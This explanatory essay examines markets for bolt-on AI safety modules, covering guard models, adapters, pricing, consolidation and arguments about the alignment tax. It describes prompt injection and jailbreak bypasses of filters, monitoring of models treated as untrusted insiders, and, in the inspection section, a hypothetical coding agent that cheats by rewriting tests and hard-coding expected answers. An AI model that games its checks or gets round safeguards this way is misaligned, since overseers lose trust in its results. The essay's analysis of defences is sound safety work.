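# Markets for cheap bolt-on AI safety modules and the incentives they create

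## What a bolt-on safety module is, and who sells and buys it

A bolt-on safety module is a product that a company attaches to an AI system somebody else built to make it safer. Most are software filters that check the text going into or coming out of a language model and block whatever breaks a set of rules. Sellers usually call them guardrails. A company can add, replace or remove one without rebuilding the underlying model, so a market can form, with vendors, prices and free alternatives. It is unclear whether a large supply of cheap modules makes AI safer, because a company can use a module either to supplement careful work or to replace it.

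The alternative is to train safety into the model itself. The developer, the company that trains the model, can run it through many harmful requests with good and bad answers attached, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it tends to refuse. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, a 2025 Apple paper by Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, describes the trade-off. Trained-in safety requires no extra computing when the model runs. But the refusals sit in the same weights as everything else, so fixing a newly found weakness means retraining and redeploying the whole model. The safety training also often makes the model somewhat worse at ordinary work. A separate filter can be changed quickly without altering the model, but it requires extra computing on every request. A company can use both.

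### One request through a guarded chatbot

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The shop is the deployer, the company that builds the model into a product. The chatbot can look up orders, open documents and issue refunds. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, links to the courier's damage report and asks for a refund.

An input filter checks a message before the model receives it. It can catch a jailbreak (wording meant to talk a model out of its rules) or a credit card number that the customer pasted in by mistake. It can't check the model's answer, and many bad exchanges start with an innocent question. If it checks only the typed message, it also misses the damage report, which the chatbot opens later. Attackers use that gap for prompt injection, hiding instructions in a document or web page so that the model follows them as if the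 user had typed them. Some products now cover part of the gap. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks documents as well as messages, and for some agents it can scan the output of outside tools, according to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a product list last updated on November 20, 2026.

The output filter checks the draft reply and can block an insult, another customer's home address, or legal advice that the shop does not want to give. It cannot check whether a statement is true unless the shop supplies reference documents to compare it with. It also usually checks one conversation at a time, so it can miss a harmful task that someone splits across ten accounts, because each piece looks harmless.

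To pay the refund, the model sends the shop's payment software a structured command, known as a tool call, that specifies a refund, the order number and the amount, $240. A filter built to catch offensive prose would not flag this command. An action check compares it with the shop's rules, such as a ceiling on refunds or a requirement that the order belong to the person asking. The check would block a refund of $24,000, but it cannot verify that the parcel was really broken. Agent Security Index lists several products that screen tool calls, including Check Point AI Guardrails and Fortinet's FortiAIGate.

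Vendors often bundle these checks. According to the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, a single "guardrail" combines filters for harmful content, forbidden topics, particular words, sensitive personal information and images. It checks both prompts and responses and works with any text or image model. Customers can also connect models that run outside Amazon's machines, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists OpenAI's and Google's among them.

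### Guard models and adapters

The simplest filters match lists of words. Most of the interesting ones are guard models, which are separate, usually smaller AI models that classify another model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. A vendor collects example prompts and replies, labels each as safe or unsafe, and trains the guard until its scores separate the two groups. The guard then scores new prompts, replies or both, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the deployer picks.

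A guard model is inefficient because it processes from scratch text that the main model has already processed in detail. Krishna and colleagues measured this with a main model of 7 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the model's weights). A guard of the same size added 100% to the computation. A guard of 25 million parameters added less than 1% but was much weaker on one hard task, spotting factual errors in summaries. On that task, the large guard had a 0.89 probability of rating a random bad case as worse than a random good one, compared with 0.61 for the small guard, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

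Their alternative is an adapter, a small network that runs alongside the main model and takes the model's intermediate calculations as input without changing them. On the summary task it scored 0.88 with under 1% extra computing. The gains were smaller on hate speech, where the adapter scored 0.98 against the small guard's 0.92, and on unsafe prompts and replies, where it scored 0.93 against 0.90. The large guard did no better than the small one on one of those tests, so Krishna and colleagues suspect that they had not found the best way to train it, and they avoid claiming that adapters beat large guards.

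So far the adapter only classifies. A second type steers what the model writes. At each step a language model gives every possible next word (strictly, word fragment, or token) a score, and the adapter produces its own set of scores. The system blends the two:

*p* = softmax[ λ · *z*(model) + (1 − λ) · *z*(adapter) ]

Here *z* stands for the scores, and softmax is the standard function that turns scores into probabilities. When λ is 1, only the original model's scores count, and when it is 0, only the adapter's do. The operator can change λ at any time without retraining. In the version that worked best, a classifying adapter first checks the prompt. λ stays at 1 if the prompt looks safe, and the steering adapter takes over if it looks unsafe.

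Krishna and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, a small open model with no explicit safety training. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests scored by how much specific, convincing help the model gives. They measured ordinary usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following.

| Method | Cut in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench performance kept | Added computing |
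| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 93% | 90% | none |
| Small adapter, always on | 45% | 91% | under 1% |
| Larger adapter, always on | 86% | 92% | about 6% |
| Small adapter, on for flagged prompts | 93% | 98% | under 2% |
| Larger adapter, on for flagged prompts | 83% | no discernible loss | under 8% |

The small adapter is mediocre when applied to every prompt, because increasing its strength quickly degrades ordinary answers. If it is applied only to prompts that a classifier flags as harmful, it can run at full strength without affecting ordinary answers. Safety then depends on the classifier, which Krishna and colleagues name as a limitation, because any harmful prompt it misses goes to a model with no safety training. They also combined at most two adapters, so it is unknown how five or six would behave together.

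A guard model needs only text, so an outside vendor can sell the same one to customers of any developer. An adapter needs access to the main model's internals and has to be trained against that particular model, so for a closed model the developer has to make the adapter or cooperate with whoever does. An operator who finds the refusals annoying can also set λ to 1 and get the unprotected model back.

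### Detection rate, false positive rate and alignment tax

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a module catches. If a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the filter flags 180, the rate is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. If it flags 50 out of 10,000 harmless requests, the rate is 0.5%. Either number means little without the other, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate. The results also depend on how many messages of each kind arrive. If the shop gets 10,000 harmless messages and 20 harmful ones in a day, the filter blocks 18 harmful messages and 50 from ordinary customers.

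Those 50 customers are part of what people in AI safety call the alignment tax. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI aligned rather than leaving it unaligned. The cost can be money, delay or lost ability. If a chatbot settles 80 of 100 complaints without a filter and 76 with one, the tax is those 4 complaints plus the cost of running the filter. Krishna and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for lost performance on ordinary tasks. In their table, the tax falls from 10 points under fine-tuning to 2 with the targeted small adapter. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, separates efforts to get people to pay the tax from efforts to reduce it. Cheap modules mostly belong to the second group.

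### The market in late 2026

The market is young but already crowded. On November 20, 2026, Agent Security Index listed 102 security tools for AI agents in six categories, including identity systems, logging and attack-testing services. The category closest to the bolt-on module described here, filters that sit in front of or around a language model, had 17 products. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) uses a broader definition and counts more than a hundred products that cover prompts, model traffic and related data. Zeltser, a security executive who co-maintains the catalogue behind that count, calls these products runtime guardrails and says they are the largest group in the catalogue.

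The cheapest modules are free. Five of the 17 filters on the index are open source or have an open-source edition, including Meta's Purple Llama collection, which contains the Llama Guard classifiers, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for writing one's own rules. These are free to download, but the deployer still pays for the machines that run the guard and the staff who keep it working. Free tools may also stop receiving updates. Agent Security Index notes that the developers of LLM Guard, one of the five, archived it in July 2026 and no longer maintain it, and that the last code change to Vigil, another of the five, dates from January 2024.

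Cloud companies sell filtering by volume. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its content filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). A text unit is 1,000 characters, and AWS charges for the prompt and the reply separately, according to the software vendor Wring. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* still listed the US price as $0.15 in May 2026. AWS's European price page showed a higher price, about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, in July 2026.

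Filtering a 2,000-character prompt and a reply of the same length uses four text units, which cost $0.0006 at the US price. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its top model. At roughly four characters to a token, the same exchange costs about $0.024 on that model. The content filter therefore adds around 2.5% to the bill, and a second filter for forbidden topics, at the same price, would bring the increase to 5%. The share would be larger on a cheaper model, but one filter would still cost only $600 per million exchanges.

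Specialist startups have to compete with that, and some compete on speed. In September 2026, Lasso Security announced a $30 million funding round and a filter that, by its own benchmarks, takes under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors. Larger firms have bought other startups. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, CalypsoAI's product belongs to the networking company F5, and Prompt Security is part of SentinelOne. Some buyers come from outside the security industry. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, announced in September 2026 that it was acquiring Guardrails AI. Anaconda, known for its distribution of the Python programming language, bought Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

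Estimates of the share of products already acquired vary. Agent Security Index tags 28 of its 102 tools (27%) as "acquired or parent-owned", including 6 of the 17 filters (35%). These figures are best read as upper limits because the label covers more than acquisitions. Zeltser's wider catalogue, as of July, lists more than one in ten products as absorbed by acquirers. Both shares are large for a market a few years old, and Zeltser expects the crowded parts to keep consolidating. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, went further in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), saying that standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" and will end up inside network gateways and the model providers' own guardrails.

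### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on November 9, describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply for it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release, confirms that the safeguards are the only difference. Both versions cost the same per token, but customers must pass a vetting process to get Mythos.

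The mechanism dates from the launch of the first pair in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards as "separate AI systems" that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding. When a safeguard was triggered, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they caught some harmless requests.

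Because the safeguards were separate from the model, Anthropic could change them after the model went on sale. By July 1 it had added a classifier that blocked a particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August it loosened its biology safeguards, cutting blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

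The next version, 5.1, allows an unusually direct measurement of the alignment tax. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, so any consistent gap between them comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, according to Anthropic figures reproduced in paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the tax could be well below or above the measured 5.1 points. Anthropic also reported that the updated cyber safeguards in 5.1 block 60% fewer harmless requests, so the part of the tax they cause has probably fallen since.

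Fable's classifiers are technically separable from the model, but Anthropic does not sell them. It built both the model and the classifiers, and it decides who may use the model with looser ones. In the open market, the deployer makes that decision.

### Who deals with whom

The full chain has five parties:

```
developer (model)  --+
                     +-->  deployer  -->  user  -->  third party
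vendor (module)    --+
```

The developer supplies the model and the vendor supplies the module. The deployer, who usually pays for both, combines them and offers the result to users. Third parties are people or organizations outside these dealings whom the system can still harm, such as a customer whose address leaks into someone else's chat or a company that a user attacks with the model's help. One firm can hold several of these roles. For example, Meta trains models and gives away guard models, and AWS rents out models and sells filters for them. The deployer normally chooses the module, but much of the harm from a bad one falls on users and third parties, who have no say in the choice and often no way of knowing it was made.

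There are three main views on whether this market is good for safety. The first is that cheap add-ons help, because they make precautions less expensive and give some protection to deployers who would otherwise have none. The second is that they harm safety, because weak products crowd out strong ones and give companies an excuse to release riskier systems or skip deeper work. The third is that the same module can help or harm, depending on the rules about who tests it, who is liable when it fails and what counts as compliance.

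## The case that cheap add-ons would improve safety

The case for cheap add-ons depends on a guess that many companies would spend a little on safety but few would spend a lot. If that is right, lowering the price of a precaution protects more systems than urging companies to care more.

In a talk posted online as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), Paul Christiano distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. LessWrong's wiki entry *Alignment Tax* explains both. Paying the tax requires the will to hold a system back until it is aligned, while reducing it means making the aligned version cheap enough that developers would choose it anyway. The entry also describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment makes a system useless, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

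Making safeguards cheaper can lead more deployers to use them, even if none becomes more conscientious. A deployer willing to add 3% to its bill will turn down a safeguard that adds 10% but accept one that adds 2.5%, roughly what Amazon's content filter adds to the cost of a top model.

The distinction fits bolt-on modules imperfectly. Christiano's second route is to make the algorithms easier to align, and a filter doesn't change the algorithm. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted in a comment under Christiano's post that the alignment tax there covers only the work of getting an AI to try to do what people want, not making it competent or coping with its effects on society. A filter that deletes credit card numbers doesn't affect what the model is trying to do. A cheap module therefore lowers the cost of a precaution but may leave the alignment tax unchanged. Someone who favours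 cheap modules can accept this, since blocking a leak is still useful.

### Alignment as a service

The argument about adoption is clearest in the comments under *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022). In the post, Nardo asks what alignment work could look like with more than 6,000 full-time researchers and software developers, and proposes combining many partial safety techniques into one assembly instead of waiting for a single complete solution.

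A commenter called DragonGod argued that companies can fit modular techniques into systems they already run, whereas other approaches require them to design a system for safety from the start. A convenient "alignment as a service" product could therefore reach organisations that would never spend time or development work on alignment. "No one genuinely wants to build misaligned systems," DragonGod wrote, so on this view the main obstacle is the expense and effort of alignment. DragonGod also thought that such a service could ease the field's coordination problems. A careless rival can undercut a company if safety adds 20% to its costs, but if safety adds only 2%, the company can probably stay in business without waiting for an agreement with its rivals.

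Jon Garcia, another commenter, doubted that developers competing on power and efficiency would add 20 layers of safeguards unless they believed that going without would lead to lost profit, bad press or bad reviews. Nardo replied that companies already routinely use assemblies of cryptographic tools, a point DragonGod thought deserved more emphasis. For example, an online shop encrypts card payments with software that somebody else wrote, and hardly anyone on its staff needs to know how it works.

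The cryptography comparison is good evidence that companies will install security they don't understand, but weaker evidence that the result will be secure. A commenter, Dalcy, pointed out that cryptographers can prove that certain properties survive when they combine their tools. Less formal safety techniques, such as guard models, may interact in unexpected ways that a misaligned AI could exploit. Buyers also often cannot tell a good guard model from a bad one.

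People also disagree about how much stacking modules helps. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 80% of the 20% that gets past the first, so together they catch 96%, but if they miss the same requests, they still catch only 80%. The commenter johnswentworth thought alignment ideas typically fail in the same places, because the same hard problems defeat most of them. An extra module can even reduce safety. Nardo acknowledged that a tool that lets people inspect or alter an AI's internal state might let the AI modify itself if the AI gained access to the tool.

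Charlie Steiner's objection was more basic. He argued that layers of protection suit a system that already works and needs shielding from accidents. Preventing every accident would not make an AI with bad goals friendly, just as combining features from twenty fusion reactor designs that don't work would not produce one that does. DragonGod answered that modules serve to limit the damage from an AI with imperfect goals, which is a separate project from giving an AI good goals. DragonGod seems right about the shop's chatbot, because it mostly does its job and the shop wants fewer leaks and mistaken refunds. Steiner's objection is much stronger against attempts to make a very capable, badly aligned system safe by adding modules.

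### Safety work that pays for itself

Some safety work might be a net benefit to the companies that do it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) uses the term "negative alignment tax" for cases where a system's alignment makes it more capable. A related term, "alignment windfall", means an investment that a company expects to help align powerful future AI and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Companies would make such investments out of self-interest, and their competitors would have to follow.

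The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's replies and pick the better ones. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the main model until it writes replies that the second model scores highly. This makes the main model less toxic and much better at conversation and following instructions. The leading labs all adopted RLHF, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that they did so to stay competitive, probably not out of concern about extinction. The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that this kind of training improved the abilities of large models. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse.

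People disagree about how much the example of RLHF shows. The essay calls RLHF imperfect and says that it probably won't scale. One commenter argued that raters reward helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that the gain in ability comes from the helpfulness. If a developer told the raters to ignore harm, the model would probably be at least as capable and would refuse fewer requests. The reply was that RLHF accounts for much of the difference in behaviour between GPT-4 and its untuned version, which goes far beyond refusals. Both points can be true, because RLHF as a whole can be worth it to developers even though training for harmlessness may make the model less useful. Another commenter added that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

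RLHF is also a poor precedent for bolt-on modules, because it changes the model's weights. The essay favours building safety into a system's architecture over "merely 'bolting on' security or containment measures". By contrast, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 suggests that separate safeguards carry an ordinary positive tax.

Some modules could still save the companies that buy them more than they cost, because they prevent harm that would have fallen on the buyer. A check that stops a mistaken refund of $24,000 saves the shop $24,000, and a monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a database pays for itself the first time. But a filter that stops a customer from using the shop's chatbot to plan a fraud against somebody else saves the shop very little, unless the fraud would have led to a lawsuit or a news story.

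Marius Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026) makes the broadest commercial case. Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expects AI agents to take over a growing share of economic work and their human overseers to need tools to monitor and control them. The market could be very large, since companies already spend 5–10% of their IT budgets on security. Vendors would learn from failures in real use, which outside researchers seldom see, and could add layers of defence that the AI labs leave out.

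This case depends on what Hobbhahn calls the transfer argument, that lessons from making today's systems safer will carry over to much more capable ones. If they don't, turning research into a product is a distraction. Customers can also draw a vendor away from safety work. A company might start by selling safety tests to AI labs and then find that the labs will pay more for capability tests, or for training environments that make models stronger. Hobbhahn considers safety monitoring the most promising product but says that nobody has yet verified this in practice. Hobbhahn also has a stake in the answer, since the essay accompanied Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo is building monitors for AI coding agents, first for companies at the frontier of agent development or use and later for a broader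 market (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Expensive protection for a few dangerous tasks

A safeguard that is very expensive per use can still add little to a lab's total bill if the lab rarely uses it. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Ozzie Gooen, 2026) uses this point to answer the standard objection that a lab which pays for costly safety measures will lose to one that doesn't. Gooen argues that the objection assumes the lab applies the measures to every task. If most of the catastrophic risk lies in under 1% of tasks, the lab can reserve the expensive treatment for those. It could run many extra checks while the model works, or hand the task to a different, more heavily vetted model.

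If the treatment multiplies the cost of a task by *k*, and a company applies it to a fraction *f* of its work, then

average cost = 1 + *f* × (*k* − 1)

where 1 is the cost without treatment. For treatment that costs ten times as much, applied to 1% of tasks, this gives 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 1.09, a rise of 9%. In money, a million exchanges at $0.024 each cost $24,000. Ten-times treatment for all of them would cost $240,000. Treating only 10,000 of them brings the bill to $26,160. Gooen's own example is a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions, which comes to almost 10%.

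The formula treats every task as equally large. Dangerous tasks may well be long ones, such as a week of work on a company's servers. If 1% of tasks use 10% of the computing, then *f* is 0.1 and the bill rises by 90%.

Above all, somebody has to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. A cheap module is well suited to this because it can scan everything and pass on what looks risky, as the classifier did in Apple's adapter experiment. But the module's mistakes raise costs as well as reduce safety. The table below is based on a million requests of equal size, 1% of them dangerous, with treatment at ten times the normal cost.

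| Sorter | Dangerous requests missed | Share of all requests treated | Rise in average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 90% detection, 0.5% false positives | 1,000 | 1.4% | 13% |
| 90% detection, 5% false positives | 1,000 | 5.9% | 53% |

Running the sorter also costs money. With a 5% false positive rate, most of the extra money is spent on treating harmless requests, because they outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. The 1,000 dangerous requests that the sorter misses get no special treatment, so improving the treatment doesn't help with them, and an attacker who learns what the sorter misses can send more requests like them.

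Gooen suggests two ways to separate out the critical work. The first is to get better at judging which tasks matter most. Some cases are fairly obvious, since developing a frontier AI model is critical and a major corporate database migration matters more than a local one. The second is to confine the danger to a small part of the work, as companies do when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request. The second method looks more dependable because it relies on a rule about what the system can access rather than a guess about what a request means. Gooen concedes that risk might be spread across too many tasks for either method to work, but doesn't expect this.

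### Misuse that only context reveals

Deliberate misuse is harder to sort because a harmful request can look exactly like a harmless one. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so to avoid writing phishing emails it would have to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

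Bolt-on modules sit outside the model, so deployers can add checks that draw on information the developer often can't have. An online shop, for example, knows which customer placed which order. A bank can let its fraud team discuss scams in detail, while a toy shop can block the subject entirely. This context is a strong reason for a deployer with useful records and a narrow purpose to run some checks itself.

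It gives much less support to a general-purpose filter. A filter that reads only the draft email has no more context than the model had, and the person writing a phishing email will keep the incriminating part somewhere else. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which protect the recipient and are separate from the AI system. They also expect companies to do better by reviewing accounts afterwards than by judging each query as it arrives, since an account may contain hundreds of queries. On that reasoning, a monitor that keeps an account's history is more useful than a filter that checks one message at a time. The phishing example also counts against Gooen's proposal, at least for this kind of misuse, because the sorter would find nothing in the request to mark it for expensive treatment.

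Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as training a model to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user's purpose. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment, and that choosing between them takes skill. They disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are.

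Context also requires someone who can interpret it. *The factory gate fallacy*, by a cybersecurity practitioner, argues that every organisation deploying AI needs its own safety competence, just as it needs its own security staff. A cheap module gives people with that competence a tool, but a company with nobody to set the rules or read the alerts will get less out of it.

### Specialists and quick updates

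Most deployers can't afford to study attacks on language models. If a vendor spends $2 million a year on that research and has 1,000 customers, each customer's share is $2,000. The vendor can also use an attack on one customer to improve protection for the rest. These are ordinary advantages of specialisation. However, a bypass that works on one customer will probably work on the others until the vendor fixes it.

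A safeguard is quicker to fix when it is separate from the model, as with the jailbreak classifier that Anthropic added to Fable. This matters more for some problems than others. *Safety tax functions* distinguishes problems that can be solved once, such as fire risk in a building made of fire-resistant materials, from ongoing ones such as computer security, where new technology keeps creating openings for attackers. Jailbreaks seem to be ongoing. That favours parts a company can easily replace, but their purchase price understates their cost because they need continual updates. A free filter whose developers have stopped updating it, like LLM Guard, will probably protect less each year.

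In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into current ways of building models, so that a developer can introduce them quickly if it has to. Their first line of defence against a model with bad goals is better training. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if training has failed. A major developer thus sees value in protection outside the model, though as an addition to training and not a substitute for it. Some of this monitoring also reads the model's internal activations, which an outside vendor usually can't do with a closed model.

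### How well a module has to work

A low price is enough to get modules installed and to keep a careful company competitive. The other benefits require the module to prevent some harm. How much harm it must prevent depends on who installs it and what they would have done otherwise.

Suppose 50 companies run thorough safety programmes that prevent 90% of the harm their systems would cause, and no other company does anything. If each company's systems would cause one unit of harm, the programmes prevent 45 units. If 550 other companies then install a cheap filter that prevents 40% of harm, they prevent another 220 units, for a total of 265. Even if the 50 careful companies replace their programmes with the filter, the total is 240, more than five times the original figure. With all 600 companies using only the filter, it would need to prevent only 7.5% of harm to match the original 45 units.

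These made-up numbers show the adoption argument at its strongest, because they assume that risk is spread evenly and that most companies start with no protection. They leave out companies that take on riskier work because they feel protected. The result can also reverse if the careful companies run the most dangerous systems. Suppose each of those 50 systems would cause 20 units of harm instead of one. The thorough programmes would then prevent 900 units. If the filter replaced them, the 50 companies would prevent only 400 units and the new users would prevent 220, for a total of 620.

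## The case that cheap add-ons would weaken safety

In the calculation with 600 companies, the cheap filter prevented 40% of the harm at every company that installed it. Engineers who study accidents would doubt that any filter has such a fixed effect. The harm a filter prevents depends on the model behind it, what that model can do, who uses it and how staff respond to an alert, so a filter that works well at one company may do very little at another.

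### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, gives the standard statement of this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011): "Safety is a system property, not a component property." A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system made of reliable components can still be unsafe, meaning that it causes unacceptable losses.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during descent, which was normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked correctly, but the designers had missed how they would interact.

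A guarded chatbot can fail in the same way. Suppose the online shop adds a privacy filter that masks any long string of digits, in case it is a credit card number. A customer with two open orders asks for a refund and gives a 16-digit order number, which the filter masks. Without the number, the model can't tell which order the customer means, so it picks the most recent. The action check confirms that this order belongs to the customer and that the amount is under the ceiling, so the shop refunds the wrong order. Testing each part alone would not have revealed this problem.

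A good record in one system is therefore weak evidence about another. Leveson's *Safety as a System Property* (1995) describes software that had no dangerous effects in one radiation therapy machine, the Therac-20, but killed people when it controlled another, the Therac-25. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), Boeing relied on similar evidence when it argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked in a military tanker. The version in the MAX differed in ways that pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A vendor that offers results from a bank's chatbot as evidence about a hospital's makes the same kind of argument. Kroll and colleagues list handing safety over to guard models, filters and prompts as a current example of mistaking safe components for a safe system.

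An added part can also cause accidents. Leveson warned in a 1995 article that extra complexity meant to make software safer "may cause more accidents than it prevents". In 2024, a badly formatted update to a popular security scanning tool crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that two guard models sometimes wrote harmful material when they should have been classifying it.

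None of this rules out add-ons. In Leveson's method, engineers first identify the dangerous states a system could reach, then either design them out or control them with protections such as interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. Some of those protections can sit in a single component. A shop that started with the dangerous state "the chatbot refunds the wrong order" would have a good chance of noticing the masking problem.

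The argument also counts against relying on trained-in safety alone. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) holds that engineers can design safety into systems but "never solely into AI models", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. So a critic who cites Leveson against filters can't offer a better-trained model as the whole answer. The argument still counts against installing a module without working out how the system could hurt someone, and a low price makes that easier.

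### Inspection at the end of the line

Quality control experts reached a similar conclusion about factories. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to build quality into the product instead, as the Institute for Manufacturing words it in *Deming's 14 points*. By the time an inspector sees a part, the factory has made it well or badly. In *Inspection is too late*, Hunter quotes a line that Deming credited to Harold Dodge, "You can not inspect quality into a product."

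*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay on a European Commission discussion site, applies this to AI. It argues that output classifiers and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) look for failures after training has produced the tendency to fail. The essay promotes a rival product that acts on a model's internal state, so its author has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

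Arithmetic alone gives no reason to choose between improving the model and improving the filter. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 200 requests in every million and a filter catches 90% of them, so that 20 get through. Halving either the model's failure rate or the filter's miss rate would cut that to 10.

A model that is blocked from misbehaving in one way may find another. Suppose a coding agent tends to cheat when its program fails a test. A vendor adds a filter that blocks commands to delete test files, so the agent rewrites the tests to pass every time. The vendor blocks that too, and the agent writes a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Training that removed the tendency to cheat would prevent all three, whereas the filter blocks only the methods that somebody has already thought of. The agent will also still cheat when customers use it without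 the filter.

Factories never gave up inspection, however. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012) points out that even car manufacturers still run final tests on every engine. Hunter adds that inspection produces useful data about whether a process has gone wrong. A filter's log could likewise show a developer where its model fails. But a bolt-on module's log usually belongs to the deployer or the vendor, and neither can retrain a closed model that the deployer rents.

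Deming could also assume that managers knew how to make a better part, but AI developers are in a weaker position. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. As long as that is true, deployers need some inspection. Deming's fourth point, that buyers should stop choosing suppliers on price and minimise total cost instead, is more useful to them than his third. For the shop, that would mean comparing how often different models misbehave before renting one, and counting the cost of the extra checks that a cheap, badly behaved model needs.

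### When the backup becomes the main protection

People who manage legal risk make a related complaint about how companies use filters. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, a 2026 opinion piece by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes how engineers under time pressure put filters on top of a general-purpose model that they can't make perfectly safe. That saves retraining the model, and one set of filters can cover many products. As a result, companies often treat guardrails as "the primary safety mechanism, not a backup".

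Filters look for predefined categories of bad output, but legal liability often depends on context. A chatbot can give plausible but wrong medical advice without using a forbidden word. Discrimination is even harder to catch. Suppose a hiring assistant rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men, and every rejection letter is polite. A filter that reads the letters one at a time will pass them all. Someone would have to compare the decisions for women and men to find the problem.

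Burt and colleagues all work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance company, and they give no figures for how many companies make this mistake. They also describe guardrails largely as cheap word filters. A good guard model can do more than that, but it would still fail in the hiring example.

Critics of cheap add-ons want companies to keep their guardrails, but they also want governance staff to ask which risks the guardrails leave uncovered, what evidence exists that they work, what happens when they fail and which other controls exist. Once a company has a filter, its staff may stop asking these questions, especially if the filter comes with paperwork that satisfies an auditor. But a small deployer might never have asked them anyway. If it would otherwise have no protection, a filter that catches obvious abuse is an improvement, even if everyone at the company overestimates it.

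### Modules that miss the same things

Adding a second filter helps only if it catches some of what the first one misses, as the earlier example of two 80% filters showed. Safety engineers call this layering defence in depth, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says it relies on the layers being independent.

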